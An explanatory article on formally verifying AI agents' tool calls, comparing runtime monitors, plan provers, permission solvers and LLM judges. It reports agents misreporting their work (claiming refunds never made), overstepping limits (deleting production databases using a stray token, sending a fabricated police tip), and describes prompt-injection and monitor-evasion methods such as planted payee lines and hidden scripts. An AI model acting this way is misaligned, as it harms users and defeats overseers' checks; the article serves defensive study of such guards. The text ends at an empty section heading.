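# Formal verification of AI agent actions and the limits of LLM judges

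## What does it mean to verify an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions it can call to look up a customer, edit a file, send money or run a command on a server. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own wrong answers without a person stepping in, so a mistake can delete a database or send a payment to the wrong person. Verifying an agent's action means establishing, without relying on the agent's own account, that the rules allowed the action and that it had the effect it should have had.

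The agent works in a loop. The model reads its input, which may be a customer's message or the output of a tool, and produces the next step as text. Software turns that text into a tool call, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model sends a closing message instead of a call. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's steps into reads, which fetch information, writes, which change something, and communications, which go to the user. In this scheme, only writes change the state, meaning the stored facts that the agent can read or change, such as database rows, files, balances and device settings. The trace is the recorded sequence of actions and the results they returned.

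An action is then a transition from a state s to a state s′. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, write it as a function:

s′ = Δ(s, t)

Here t is a tool call with its arguments. A read leaves the state unchanged, so s′ = s. The function describes a database tool reasonably well, because the same call in the same state gives the same result, but it describes a conversation poorly. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), which restates the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) in these terms, therefore treats the database tools as deterministic and the customer's replies as random. In the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer also has tools, so the next state depends on what both the agent and the customer do.

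### One refund, four questions

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund an 80-dollar order. Under the shop's policy, which is written in ordinary language, the agent must identify the customer before it opens her order, may refund only orders delivered within the last 30 days, and must pay back exactly what she paid. In the starting state s₀, the order record shows 80 dollars paid and nothing refunded. The agent identifies her, reads the order and confirms that it is eligible. These steps only read data, so the state is still s₀. The agent then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. This puts the shop in a new state s₁, in which the order is refunded and the shop's balance is 80 dollars lower. Finally, the agent tells the customer what it has done.

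Only one of those steps moved money, but we can ask four separate questions about the run, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Verifying an agent's action can mean checking whether a policy permits a single tool call, given its arguments and the state at that moment. Before a program can check this, someone has to rewrite the policy as a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement. For a refund policy, the specification might require that the amount equal the price paid and that the order was delivered no more than 30 days ago. A refund of 800 dollars on an 80-dollar order would then fail, as would a refund of 80 dollars on an order that arrived three months ago.

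Verifying an agent's action can mean checking that it took the required steps in the required order. If the agent pays before identifying the customer, and she turns out to be the right person, the database ends in s₁, exactly as in the correct run, so inspecting s₁ won't reveal the fault. *τ-bench* computes its score from the final database and the agent's messages, and the paper acknowledges that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Checking order requires a trace that contains the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing agent-security benchmarks and found that they largely lacked approvals, timestamps and state transitions. Without those, rules about sequence only flagged risky types of action, which a list of keywords would have done just as well.

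Verifying an agent's action includes checking that the final state is right. An agent handling a refund could identify the customer, read her order and then stop without breaking any rule, but she wouldn't have received her money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore defines a "safe success rate" that counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its plan satisfied the safety property.

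Verifying an agent's action includes checking whether what it told the customer is true, and several studies have found many false reports. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded customer-service runs for "false success", as when an agent announces a refund that the database has no record of. Between 45% and 48% of the failed airline and retail runs ended in false success. (Advani sorted the closing messages by pattern matching, which agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.) The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, counted 679 reports, 10.3% of its total, in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. Some false reports occur because a tool fails without indicating that it has. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value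 they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases depending on the prompt, mostly when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure.

A false message can do harm even if the database is correct. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. An agent can also base later writes on a false statement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that treated a travel booking as confirmed without ever verifying it, then created two real calendar events from the details.

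A run can pass under one of the four answers and fail under another. Cao and colleagues took runs that *τ-bench* had scored as successes and checked whether each also met six further conditions, including compliance with policy and truthful reporting of data. Depending on the model, 27–78% of the successes failed at least one. In one such run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and the tool returned "regular", but the agent then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark scored this as a success because it required only that the agent look her up and leave the database unchanged. A language model judged whether runs met the six conditions, so the 27–78% figure is subject to that model's errors. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94–95% of them. That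 review covered only violations the model had flagged, and any it missed would raise the figure.

### Proofs, monitors, tests and judges

Formal verification mathematically proves that a model of a system or plan satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. Dantas and colleagues write this as π ⊨ φ, meaning that the plan π, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the property φ. For the refund, an engineer could model the procedure as a set of stages and prove that every path to the payment passes through the identity check, regardless of the customer or purchase. Running the agent a thousand times would not prove this. But the proof applies only to the model. If the refund tool pays once in the model, but the real payment service sometimes pays twice after a timeout, the shop can lose another 80 dollars even though the proof is still valid. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*,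 adds that agents work in changing environments, so a proof made before deployment may not hold once the agent is operating in the real world.

A runtime monitor checks each call during the live run, using the proposed call, the current state, the trace so far and the specification. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a cycle in which the monitor suspends the call, computes the state s′ that would result, and applies a policy function Π that returns either Allow or Block. On Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. On Block, the monitor discards s′ and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. To enforce the identity rule, the monitor has to include a record of earlier steps in the state it examines, because the shop's database alone doesn't show whether an identity check preceded a refund. The monitor's guarantee covers the execution that occurred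 and, as Koohestani notes, proves nothing about other paths the agent might have taken.

Testing an agent means running it on a finite set of tasks with known correct outcomes and checking the results. This is often done with an end-state check, which compares the state after the task with the state the task required. A pass is evidence about those tasks on that run, and a language model can handle the same request differently the next time. On the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues ran, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 58% of the tasks.

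An LLM judge is a language model used to assess whether another model's output or trace is acceptable. Its input is text, usually the trace plus any policy and instructions the user supplies, and its output is an opinion. It can address questions for which nobody has written a specification, such as whether a courteous reply gave the customer the wrong idea about the return window. No single verdict is guaranteed to be correct, and the judge's error rate can be measured only on cases where the right answer is known.

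None of this requires verifying the neural network that proposes the refund. That would be far harder. Koohestani describes it as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and current models are too large for exhaustive proof. The practical alternative is to check what the model proposes. A program that compares the refund with the price paid will reject 800 dollars whether the model misread a digit or followed an instruction planted in an email. *Soteria* (2026) documents a run in which a model tried to skip a required eligibility check. The guard blocked the call because the procedure did not allow that tool at that stage, and it returned an error listing the allowed tools. The model corrected itself and the run continued normally. A guard cannot make the agent competent, so whether the customer gets her 80 dollars still depends on the network.

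### What a verdict rests on

A checker can approve an action that is wrong, which is a false pass, or reject one that is right, which is a false alarm. The shop's checker gives a false pass when it approves an 80-dollar refund for an order that a human colleague has already refunded by bank transfer. For a false alarm, suppose the programmer counted the 30 days from dispatch, although under the policy they start at delivery. A customer whose parcel spent a week in the post asks for a refund 28 days after it arrived, and the checker refuses because it counts 35 days.

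Asking again won't help the customer, because the checker is deterministic and always gives the same verdict on the same input, even when it is wrong. An LLM judge might get her case right one day and wrong the next, but the checker will be wrong every time, both for her and for every other customer with a slow parcel. Its consistency does make the fault easier to reproduce and fix once somebody notices it.

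Benchmarks contain errors of this sort. In another case from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules did not let her cancel. The agent correctly refused that and two other requests, then offered her a new booking for 186 dollars, which the policy allowed and she accepted. The simulated conversation happened to end before the agent could make the booking, and the run got full marks because the database had not changed. If the agent had booked the flight, the check would have failed it, because the task's designers had counted any change to the database as an error.

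A checker's guarantee also depends on its trusted base, the parts of the system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the refund monitor, this includes the monitor's own code, the specification, the delivery date in the database, the clock, and a refund tool that pays the amount it is given. It also includes the assumption that no money leaves the shop by another route. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker may influence the agent's instructions and data but cannot bypass or disable the monitor or modify the policy.

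### An authorised deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway, but the volume belonged to the live database. It used an API token, a digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. The whole thing took nine seconds, and some rental businesses then couldn't find records of customers arriving to collect their cars.

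Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out as it would have the same command from a deployment script. The token gave access to the entire account, the broadest of four levels. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent called an older API endpoint that deleted immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to that endpoint.

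The permission test had no bug as a checker. Its specification allowed any valid token of sufficient scope to delete a volume, so it permitted a deletion that nobody at PocketOS wanted. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent's configuration also contained explicit safety rules, but these were instructions to the model, and the component that carried out the deletion did not check them. When asked afterwards what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. That may well be true, but the explanation is more text from the same model and deserves about as much weight as an unchecked message that a refund has gone through.

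Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Agents have also caused harm outside databases. In October 2026, Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that the old permission checks no longer suffice because an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift. Railway had designed its interface for people who type a command knowing why they are running it.

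## What can be proved before an action runs?

Railway's server confirmed that one request carried a valid token, but this could not show what else the token allowed. A program can work that out without sending any requests, because a set of permissions amounts to a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests it allows. Engineers can also prove that a monitor applies its rules correctly to every call it could receive, or that an agent's plan obeys the rules on every path through the plan.

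### Comparing two sets of permissions

Suppose the shop wants its agent to make partial refunds. The old rule permits a refund if the amount equals the price paid and the order arrived within the last 30 days. An engineer changes "equals" to "is at most". Before the new rule goes live, she wants to know what it allows that the old rule did not. In symbols, she asks whether any request x satisfies

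New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x)

She can check this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula over numbers, text and other data. Here the formula requires an amount below the price paid and a delivery no more than 30 days ago. The solver might return a refund of 40 dollars on an 80-dollar order, which is what she intended, or a refund of −500 dollars, which is also less than 80. If the payment service treats a negative refund as a charge, the agent could take 500 dollars from a customer. The engineer adds a condition that the amount must be positive, then checks whether the rule allows any refund of zero or less. The solver finds that no values satisfy the formula. This is a proof because it covers every amount, order and date, including those nobody thought to test.

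Cedar, a permission language that Amazon Web Services uses in its products, was designed for this kind of comparison. Each policy states who is permitted or forbidden to take an action, on what, and under which conditions. Cedar denies a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

The Cedar paper uses a to-do-list application as an example. One policy lets any user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer tries to simplify these policies by removing the second and adding an exception for interns to the first. Cedar's compiler translates the old and new versions into formulas, and the solver finds a request on which they differ. An intern called Aaron could see his own lists under the old policies but can't under the new ones, because the exception applies to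 seeing lists as well as creating them. Encoding and solving questions like this took an average of 75.1 milliseconds.

With a richer policy language, the solver might never finish, or it might report a difference that could not occur in practice. Without added constraints, for example, it could base a difference on a case where team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, a cycle that Cedar's data never contains. A general rule against cycles would make some questions unanswerable, so Cedar's compiler rules them out only among the people, teams and resources that a policy refers to. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that their encoding always yields an answer, misses no real differences and reports no false ones. These guarantees require limits on what a policy can contain, such as a ban on general loops.

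NVIDIA has applied the same technique to agents. Its open-source OpenShell software runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, September 2026) introduced a policy prover for reasoning about changes to the permissions of long-running agents. Such an agent may request more access halfway through a job, and a person would otherwise have to review each request. According to NVIDIA (2026), the prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay within a maximum set by the organisation. A draft design for this check, *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, uses the Z3 solver to look for an action that the proposed policy allows but the maximum policy does not. The variables describing an action include the program making the connection, the host and port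 it connects to, and the method and path of its request.

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because it makes such comparisons decidable. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a Z3-based framework for CEL, Google's expression language. Google is concerned that agents now write policies as well as obey them, and that an agent can fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that the policy fails on real requests.

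A comparison can show that new permissions are no broader than old ones, but the old ones may have been far too broad. PocketOS's token would have passed this check if its permissions had stayed the same. To find the problem, the engineer would have had to ask a different question, such as whether the token could delete any production volume. The solver would then have returned an example of a volume the token could delete.

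Cedar also doesn't store an agent's earlier actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that this limits its use where permission depends on the order of those actions. The application has to keep any record of them and supply it with the request. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell as having the same limitation.

### Checking one call against the rules and the history

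*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor that keeps that record itself. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. An earlier proposal, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, placed an analyser in front of an agent's actions so that a malicious instruction could not take effect even if the model followed it. LeanGuard comes with a proof that its decision procedure is correct.

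When the agent proposes a call, trusted code takes a snapshot of the database and extracts the facts that the policy needs. Text from the model or from a tool's output does not count as evidence, so a note planted in an order record that claims "the customer has approved this" has no effect on the decision. LeanGuard then evaluates the policy in a context c, made up of the proposed call, the extracted facts and the history of earlier events:

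allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds in c) ∧ (every requirement holds in c) ∧ (no prohibition applies in c) ∧ (no evaluation error occurs in c)

For the shop, a permit might cover refunds in general. The requirements could then be that the amount matches the price paid, that the order arrived within 30 days and that the customer has confirmed. A prohibition could rule out refunds on orders under investigation for fraud.

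The last condition matters when data is missing. If an order has no delivery date, the 30-day requirement produces an error and LeanGuard refuses the refund. Cedar instead ignores a policy that produces an error and decides from the rest, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. If the prohibition on disputed orders produces an error, perhaps because a record lacks the fraud field, the refund can go through. Cedar's designers supply a separate validator to catch most such errors before anyone deploys the policy.

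LeanGuard's policies can refer to the past through three temporal operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| ONCE | A matching event occurred earlier | The agent has identified the customer |
| PREVIOUS | The property held at the preceding relevant event | The order was marked as delivered when the agent last read it |
| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event | The customer has not withdrawn her confirmation since giving it |

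A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. Without the second restriction, an agent that must read an order before refunding it could satisfy the rule by reading somebody else's order.

A limit of one refund per order is harder to enforce when the payment service times out without reporting whether it paid, because the agent may try again. LeanGuard therefore records the refund before calling the tool and keeps the record if the outcome is unknown, so the monitor refuses a second attempt.

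The soundness theorem states that, for every policy and every context, LeanGuard returns "allow" only if the context satisfies the admission rule above. The rule's meaning comes from LeanLTL, a mathematical definition of statements about sequences of events that is separate from the monitor's code. This separation matters because a programmer could easily write a monitor that mishandles SINCE when the history is empty or contains two confirmations. The proof rules out such mistakes for histories of any length. Lean checks the proof when an engineer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a new one.

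Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their policies contained 45 rules covering 43 tools. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the state, in 28 runs (about 2% of the total). With the guard, they executed no forbidden calls. The guard blocked calls using the same rules that defined a violation, so zero is the expected result if it works, and the violation rate without the guard is more informative.

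LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across its two guarded conditions. Fewer than that would have caused harm, because 551 of the calls did not fit the agent's own tools, mostly when a telecom agent tried to operate the customer's phone directly. Authorisation failed for 572 calls, including 338 that tried to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 that involved something that did not belong to the customer.

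### What other monitors can express

AgentSpec, Progent, CaMeL and FORGE also enforce rules outside the model, but policy authors write a different form of policy for each. The descriptions below follow Sankar and colleagues, and the last column applies each form to the shop.

| System | What the policy author specifies | A rule of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Constraints on tool calls that leave the agent with the least privilege it needs | The agent may call the refund tool only for amounts up to 100 dollars |
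| AgentSpec | A triggering event, a condition to test and a response | When the agent proposes a refund over 100 dollars, stop and ask a person |
| CaMeL | Limits on where untrusted data may flow, with the program's sequence of steps kept separate from that data | An account number found in an email may not become the destination of a refund |
| FORGE | Rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones | An order is refundable if it has arrived and its buyer belongs to the account that is logged in |

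CaMeL's restrictions address an attack that limits on amounts cannot catch. If an attacker's email persuades the agent to send a correct $80 refund to the wrong account, the refund passes every check on the amount. The fault lies in where the account number came from. FORGE makes its dependence on accurate information explicit through an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees enforcement only if the state its monitor observes meets certain conditions.

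### Checking a whole plan

A monitor can refuse a call, but it can't determine from that call whether the agent will later take a step the rules require. For example, one benchmark policy requires an agent to read back any file it writes and confirm the result, but the agent may stop after the monitor allows the write. *Soteria* therefore makes the agent write a plan and checks it before any tool runs.

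In its worked example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. Two of the airline's rules apply: the agent must verify that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and the customer must have booked within the last 24 hours. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
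4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan gives the right result for most customers, but it never checks whether the customer has already flown. Someone who booked in the morning and flew at noon could cancel the ticket that evening.

Soteria translates the plan and the rules into conditions for Dafny, an automated program verifier. Some conditions concern the plan's structure, requiring that every call satisfy its tool's requirements and that the plan never reach a point with no permitted next step. The faulty plan has no dead end at step 3, since any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

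The rule about flown trips is a statement about the sequence of calls:

∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown such that c′ ≺ c, c′ and c concern the same reservation, and c′ returned true

In words, every cancellation c must follow a call c′ that confirmed, for the same reservation, that the customer had not flown. To test this, the verifier treats the reservation's details as unknowns and works through each path in the plan, keeping a log of the calls to each relevant tool. On the path that ends in a refusal, the cancellation log is empty, so the rule holds automatically. On the path that ends in a cancellation, that log has one entry, but the log for the flown-status tool is empty. The rule requires a matching entry there, so it is false on this path, and Dafny reports an error.

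Soteria rejects the plan before it can affect anyone's ticket and reports which rule failed. The model can then revise the plan and retry up to eight times. A corrected plan calls the flown-status tool right after looking up the reservation.

The same method can check where a value came from. One airline rule requires the refund amount to depend on data from a lookup of the reservation. A plan that uses an invented figure fails the check, even if the figure is plausible.

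*Soteria* reports tests on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and a terminal. Every run under Soteria conformed to the specifications. The baselines were an unguarded agent, an LLM judge that assessed each action, and the rule-based monitors AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. No baseline exceeded 93% conformance with any model on any benchmark. On the airline tasks, 62% to 86% of AgentSpec's runs were free of violations, depending on the model.

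Soteria needed a runtime monitor as well as plan proofs to reach 100%. When its developers added components one at a time on the airline tasks, plan verification reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The model could still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never passed verification. Violations reached zero only after the developers added the monitor, which checked each call.

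Planning attempts ended in a verified plan much more often when the model could assemble plans from a library of procedures that had already passed verification. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 attempts succeeded with the library, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write each plan from scratch.

### What blocking costs

A monitor that refused every call would also achieve perfect conformance, so these systems are useful only if the agents they monitor can still complete their tasks.

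On τ²-bench, LeanGuard reduced task completion slightly. Sankar and colleagues found that agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it. With LeanGuard, they completed 68.9% when a refusal told the agent only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the failed rule and suggested what to do, such as asking the customer to confirm. Chance could plausibly explain the 1.8-point drop with this feedback (p = 0.21), but probably not the 3.8-point drop without it (p = 0.007). Individual models varied more. With feedback, success rose by 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and fell by 6.5 for the largest. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so these results are weak evidence about any one model.

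Feedback also reduced pointless repetition. Agents made 719 blocked calls with feedback, compared with 983 after bare refusals. With feedback, they recovered from 9.1% of denied actions by meeting the missing requirement and trying again, compared with 5.5% without it. Some of the denied actions should never have gone ahead, so a low recovery rate is not necessarily a failure.

LeanGuard disrupted harmless tasks far more on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker gives the agent harmful instructions directly or hides them in material it reads. LeanGuard reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission to read the customer's records but not to change anything, so the guard blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones.

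In DTap's telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, the agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with it. Most of the lost usefulness therefore came from making the agents read-only. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction also accounts for some of the protection. A shop that wants its agent to issue refunds has to permit them, and these results do not show how well a less restrictive policy would distinguish a customer's refund from an attacker's.

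A monitor could correct some of the calls it blocks. If an agent has spent 60 dollars of a 100-dollar budget and proposes to spend another 70, LeanGuard can propose 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It searches a limited set of edits and returns one only with a proof that the policy permits the edited call. Sankar and colleagues replayed their τ²-bench refusals and found that the values in the call caused 252 of them. LeanGuard found a proved repair for 88 of those 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those repairs, the edited call sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

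A permitted call may still not help the customer. The search ran only after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs often matched what a successful agent would do, but it doesn't show that supplying them would have helped the remaining tasks succeed.

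Agents often completed more tasks with Soteria's guard than without it. *Soteria* counts a task as successful only if the agent completed it without a violation, and by that measure the system beat the best baseline by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The measure favours a system that prevents violations, but this does not explain the whole gain. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% with Soteria and 53.5% without a guard, even when the unguarded agent's rule-breaking runs count as completed. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without a guard, again including the unguarded agent's rule-breaking runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed more Toolathlon tasks unguarded.

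Planning also affects cost. On airline tasks, the average cost with Opus rose from $0.32 to $0.80 because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where it needed only one plan, the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What every guarantee assumes

All these proofs start from a specification, and they cannot show that it expresses what the shop meant. For example, LeanGuard would enforce the miscounted 30-day deadline as written. It also formalises only the parts of the τ²-bench policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, so its theorem does not cover misleading replies to customers.

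The proofs also depend on true information about the world. LeanGuard assumes that the code supplying its facts reports the database faithfully. Consent is especially hard to establish as a fact, because a customer may give it in ordinary conversation. In the τ²-bench tests, another model call simulated the confirmation screen, and its mistakes could produce evidence of a confirmation the customer had not given. Soteria's plan proofs assume that each tool behaves as described. Its monitor checks the result after each call and halts if it doesn't match the description, but by then the tool has already run.

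Every call that matters must also pass through the monitor, but an agent that finds a stray key, as PocketOS's did, may be able to bypass it.

Finally, someone has to trust the software that does the checking. Cutler and colleagues proved properties of a model of Cedar in Lean, but the engine that makes the real decisions is a separate Rust program. They compare the two on large numbers of random inputs, and this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative that generates machine-checked C code from the rules. This removes the gap between the model and the running code but supports a narrower range of policies. The paper concludes that both approaches change what must be trusted but still require some trust.

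The assumption of accurate information is hardest to meet when a tool can do almost anything. A refund call includes the order and amount, but a command to run a script may contain little information about which files the script will change. Of the calls that LeanGuard stopped during DTap attacks, 13% used tools whose effects it could not model, including general shell commands, so it refused them all.

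## How does a checker know what an action really changed?

A command such as "python tidy.py" shows only which script will run, not what it will do. The script might delete temporary files, or it might read the customer list and send it to a stranger. Inspecting the script beforehand isn't enough, because a program can download more code or choose which file to open while it is running. Checking for damage afterwards is too late if the script has already sent the customer list.

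### Running a command before it counts

Tether, a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal, first runs each command where its effects are provisional. Sistla and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to five steps:

1. Tether starts the command inside a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into a scratch directory.
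2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, writes to one or contacts another computer. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the system calls into a short vocabulary of 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and uploadNet.
4. A policy engine written in Lean checks each abstract action and, if the policy allows it, updates the sensitivity labels attached to files.
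5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it throws the scratch directory away.

A program may need the reply to a network request before it can continue, so Tether decides whether to allow each request based on the actions it has recorded so far. Tether cannot undo a request once the request is sent, even if a later step violates the policy and Tether discards the command's file changes.

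The labels let Tether treat the same command differently at different times. In one example, a company wants its agent to upload a harmless status report to an outside site, but never its inventory. The report is initially labeled Public and the inventory Sensitive. The policy allows uploads only of files labeled Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
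| Upload the report | uploadNet(report, site) | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | uploadNet(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character. A monitor that looked only at the text would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether refuses the second upload because copying a file s to a destination d changes the label of d:

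σ(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

Here σ is a file's label, loc(d) is the label of the folder that holds the copy, and ⊔ gives the more restrictive of the two. The label is copied along with the data, so passing the inventory through several temporary files doesn't remove it. If the agent displays a sensitive file on its own screen, the label also applies to the agent's working memory and to whatever it later writes from memory.

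Tether can't track how data moves inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved from the first to the second, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This produces some false alarms, but it avoids missing a flow that the trace contains.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of agents doing system administration and software engineering, some of which also carried out a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but it also stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope is a large qualification because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which leaves out background processes, database queries and attacks that no system-level rule can detect. The researchers also refined their policy against runs from these benchmarks until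 it no longer blocked too much, so a new kind of work could well produce more false alarms.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and an owner might want to know about some of these. Another 17 involved reads of sensitive files. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every sensitive file on it, and the trace doesn't show whether the agent used their contents.

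For comparison, Auto Mode, the LLM judge that Claude Code uses to review commands, was tested on the same runs. With its default rules, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs, compared with 4.7% for Tether overall. In both settings, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour is not visible from the command line.

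Lean proofs show that Tether's policy keeps secret data on the machine over any sequence of abstract actions, but not that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. If it overlooks some unusual way of copying a file, the copy keeps its old label and the proof covers a different sequence of actions from the one that occurred. To test the translation, the researchers generated chains of file operations with known outcomes, carried them out by randomly chosen methods and compared Tether's verdicts with those outcomes. They also had an agent try to get past Tether. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none of them two versions later. The early failures occurred partly because Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file a second name.

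### Rules about the past

A label compresses a file's history into a single mark. A monitor can instead keep the whole trace and check rules about it written in first-order temporal logic. The logic is temporal because it has operators for time, such as the ONCE operator in LeanGuard's policies. It is first-order because a rule can use variables that stand for any payee, file or action. A rule that nothing may destroy data without approval looks like this:

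□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

The box means "at every moment" and ∀a means "for every action a". So whenever the agent takes a destructive action, an approval of that action must appear earlier in the trace.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five rules of this form to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The rules required approval before the agent destroyed data, removed a protection, moved money, sent information out, or changed a device or setting. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also on 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%, so a guard that blocked every flagged run would also block most of the harmless ones.

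The traces contained no approvals, so "ONCE approved(a)" was never true and each rule banned a type of action outright. The user sends one message at the start of each run and cannot approve anything later, so better record-keeping would not have helped. In *τ-bench*, however, the customer can reply, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives explicit permission before the agent changes something.

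Where the traces did record something useful about the past, more specific rules did better. One rule allowed a transfer only to a payee who had appeared earlier in the account's own data:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known(p))

The general rule about money alone fired on 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of harmless banking runs. The payee rule fired on 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, so false alarms fell from 11 to 6. But across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Recorded provenance must also be protected, because one planted line that resembled an account entry made the attacker a "known" payee in 94% of the flagged banking runs until the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent had made.

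None of the recorded attack traces had timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. One rule permits an agent to export data only if the owner consented within the past 24 hours. The monitor passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This test shows that the logic can express time limits, but it doesn't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

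### When the state changes after the check

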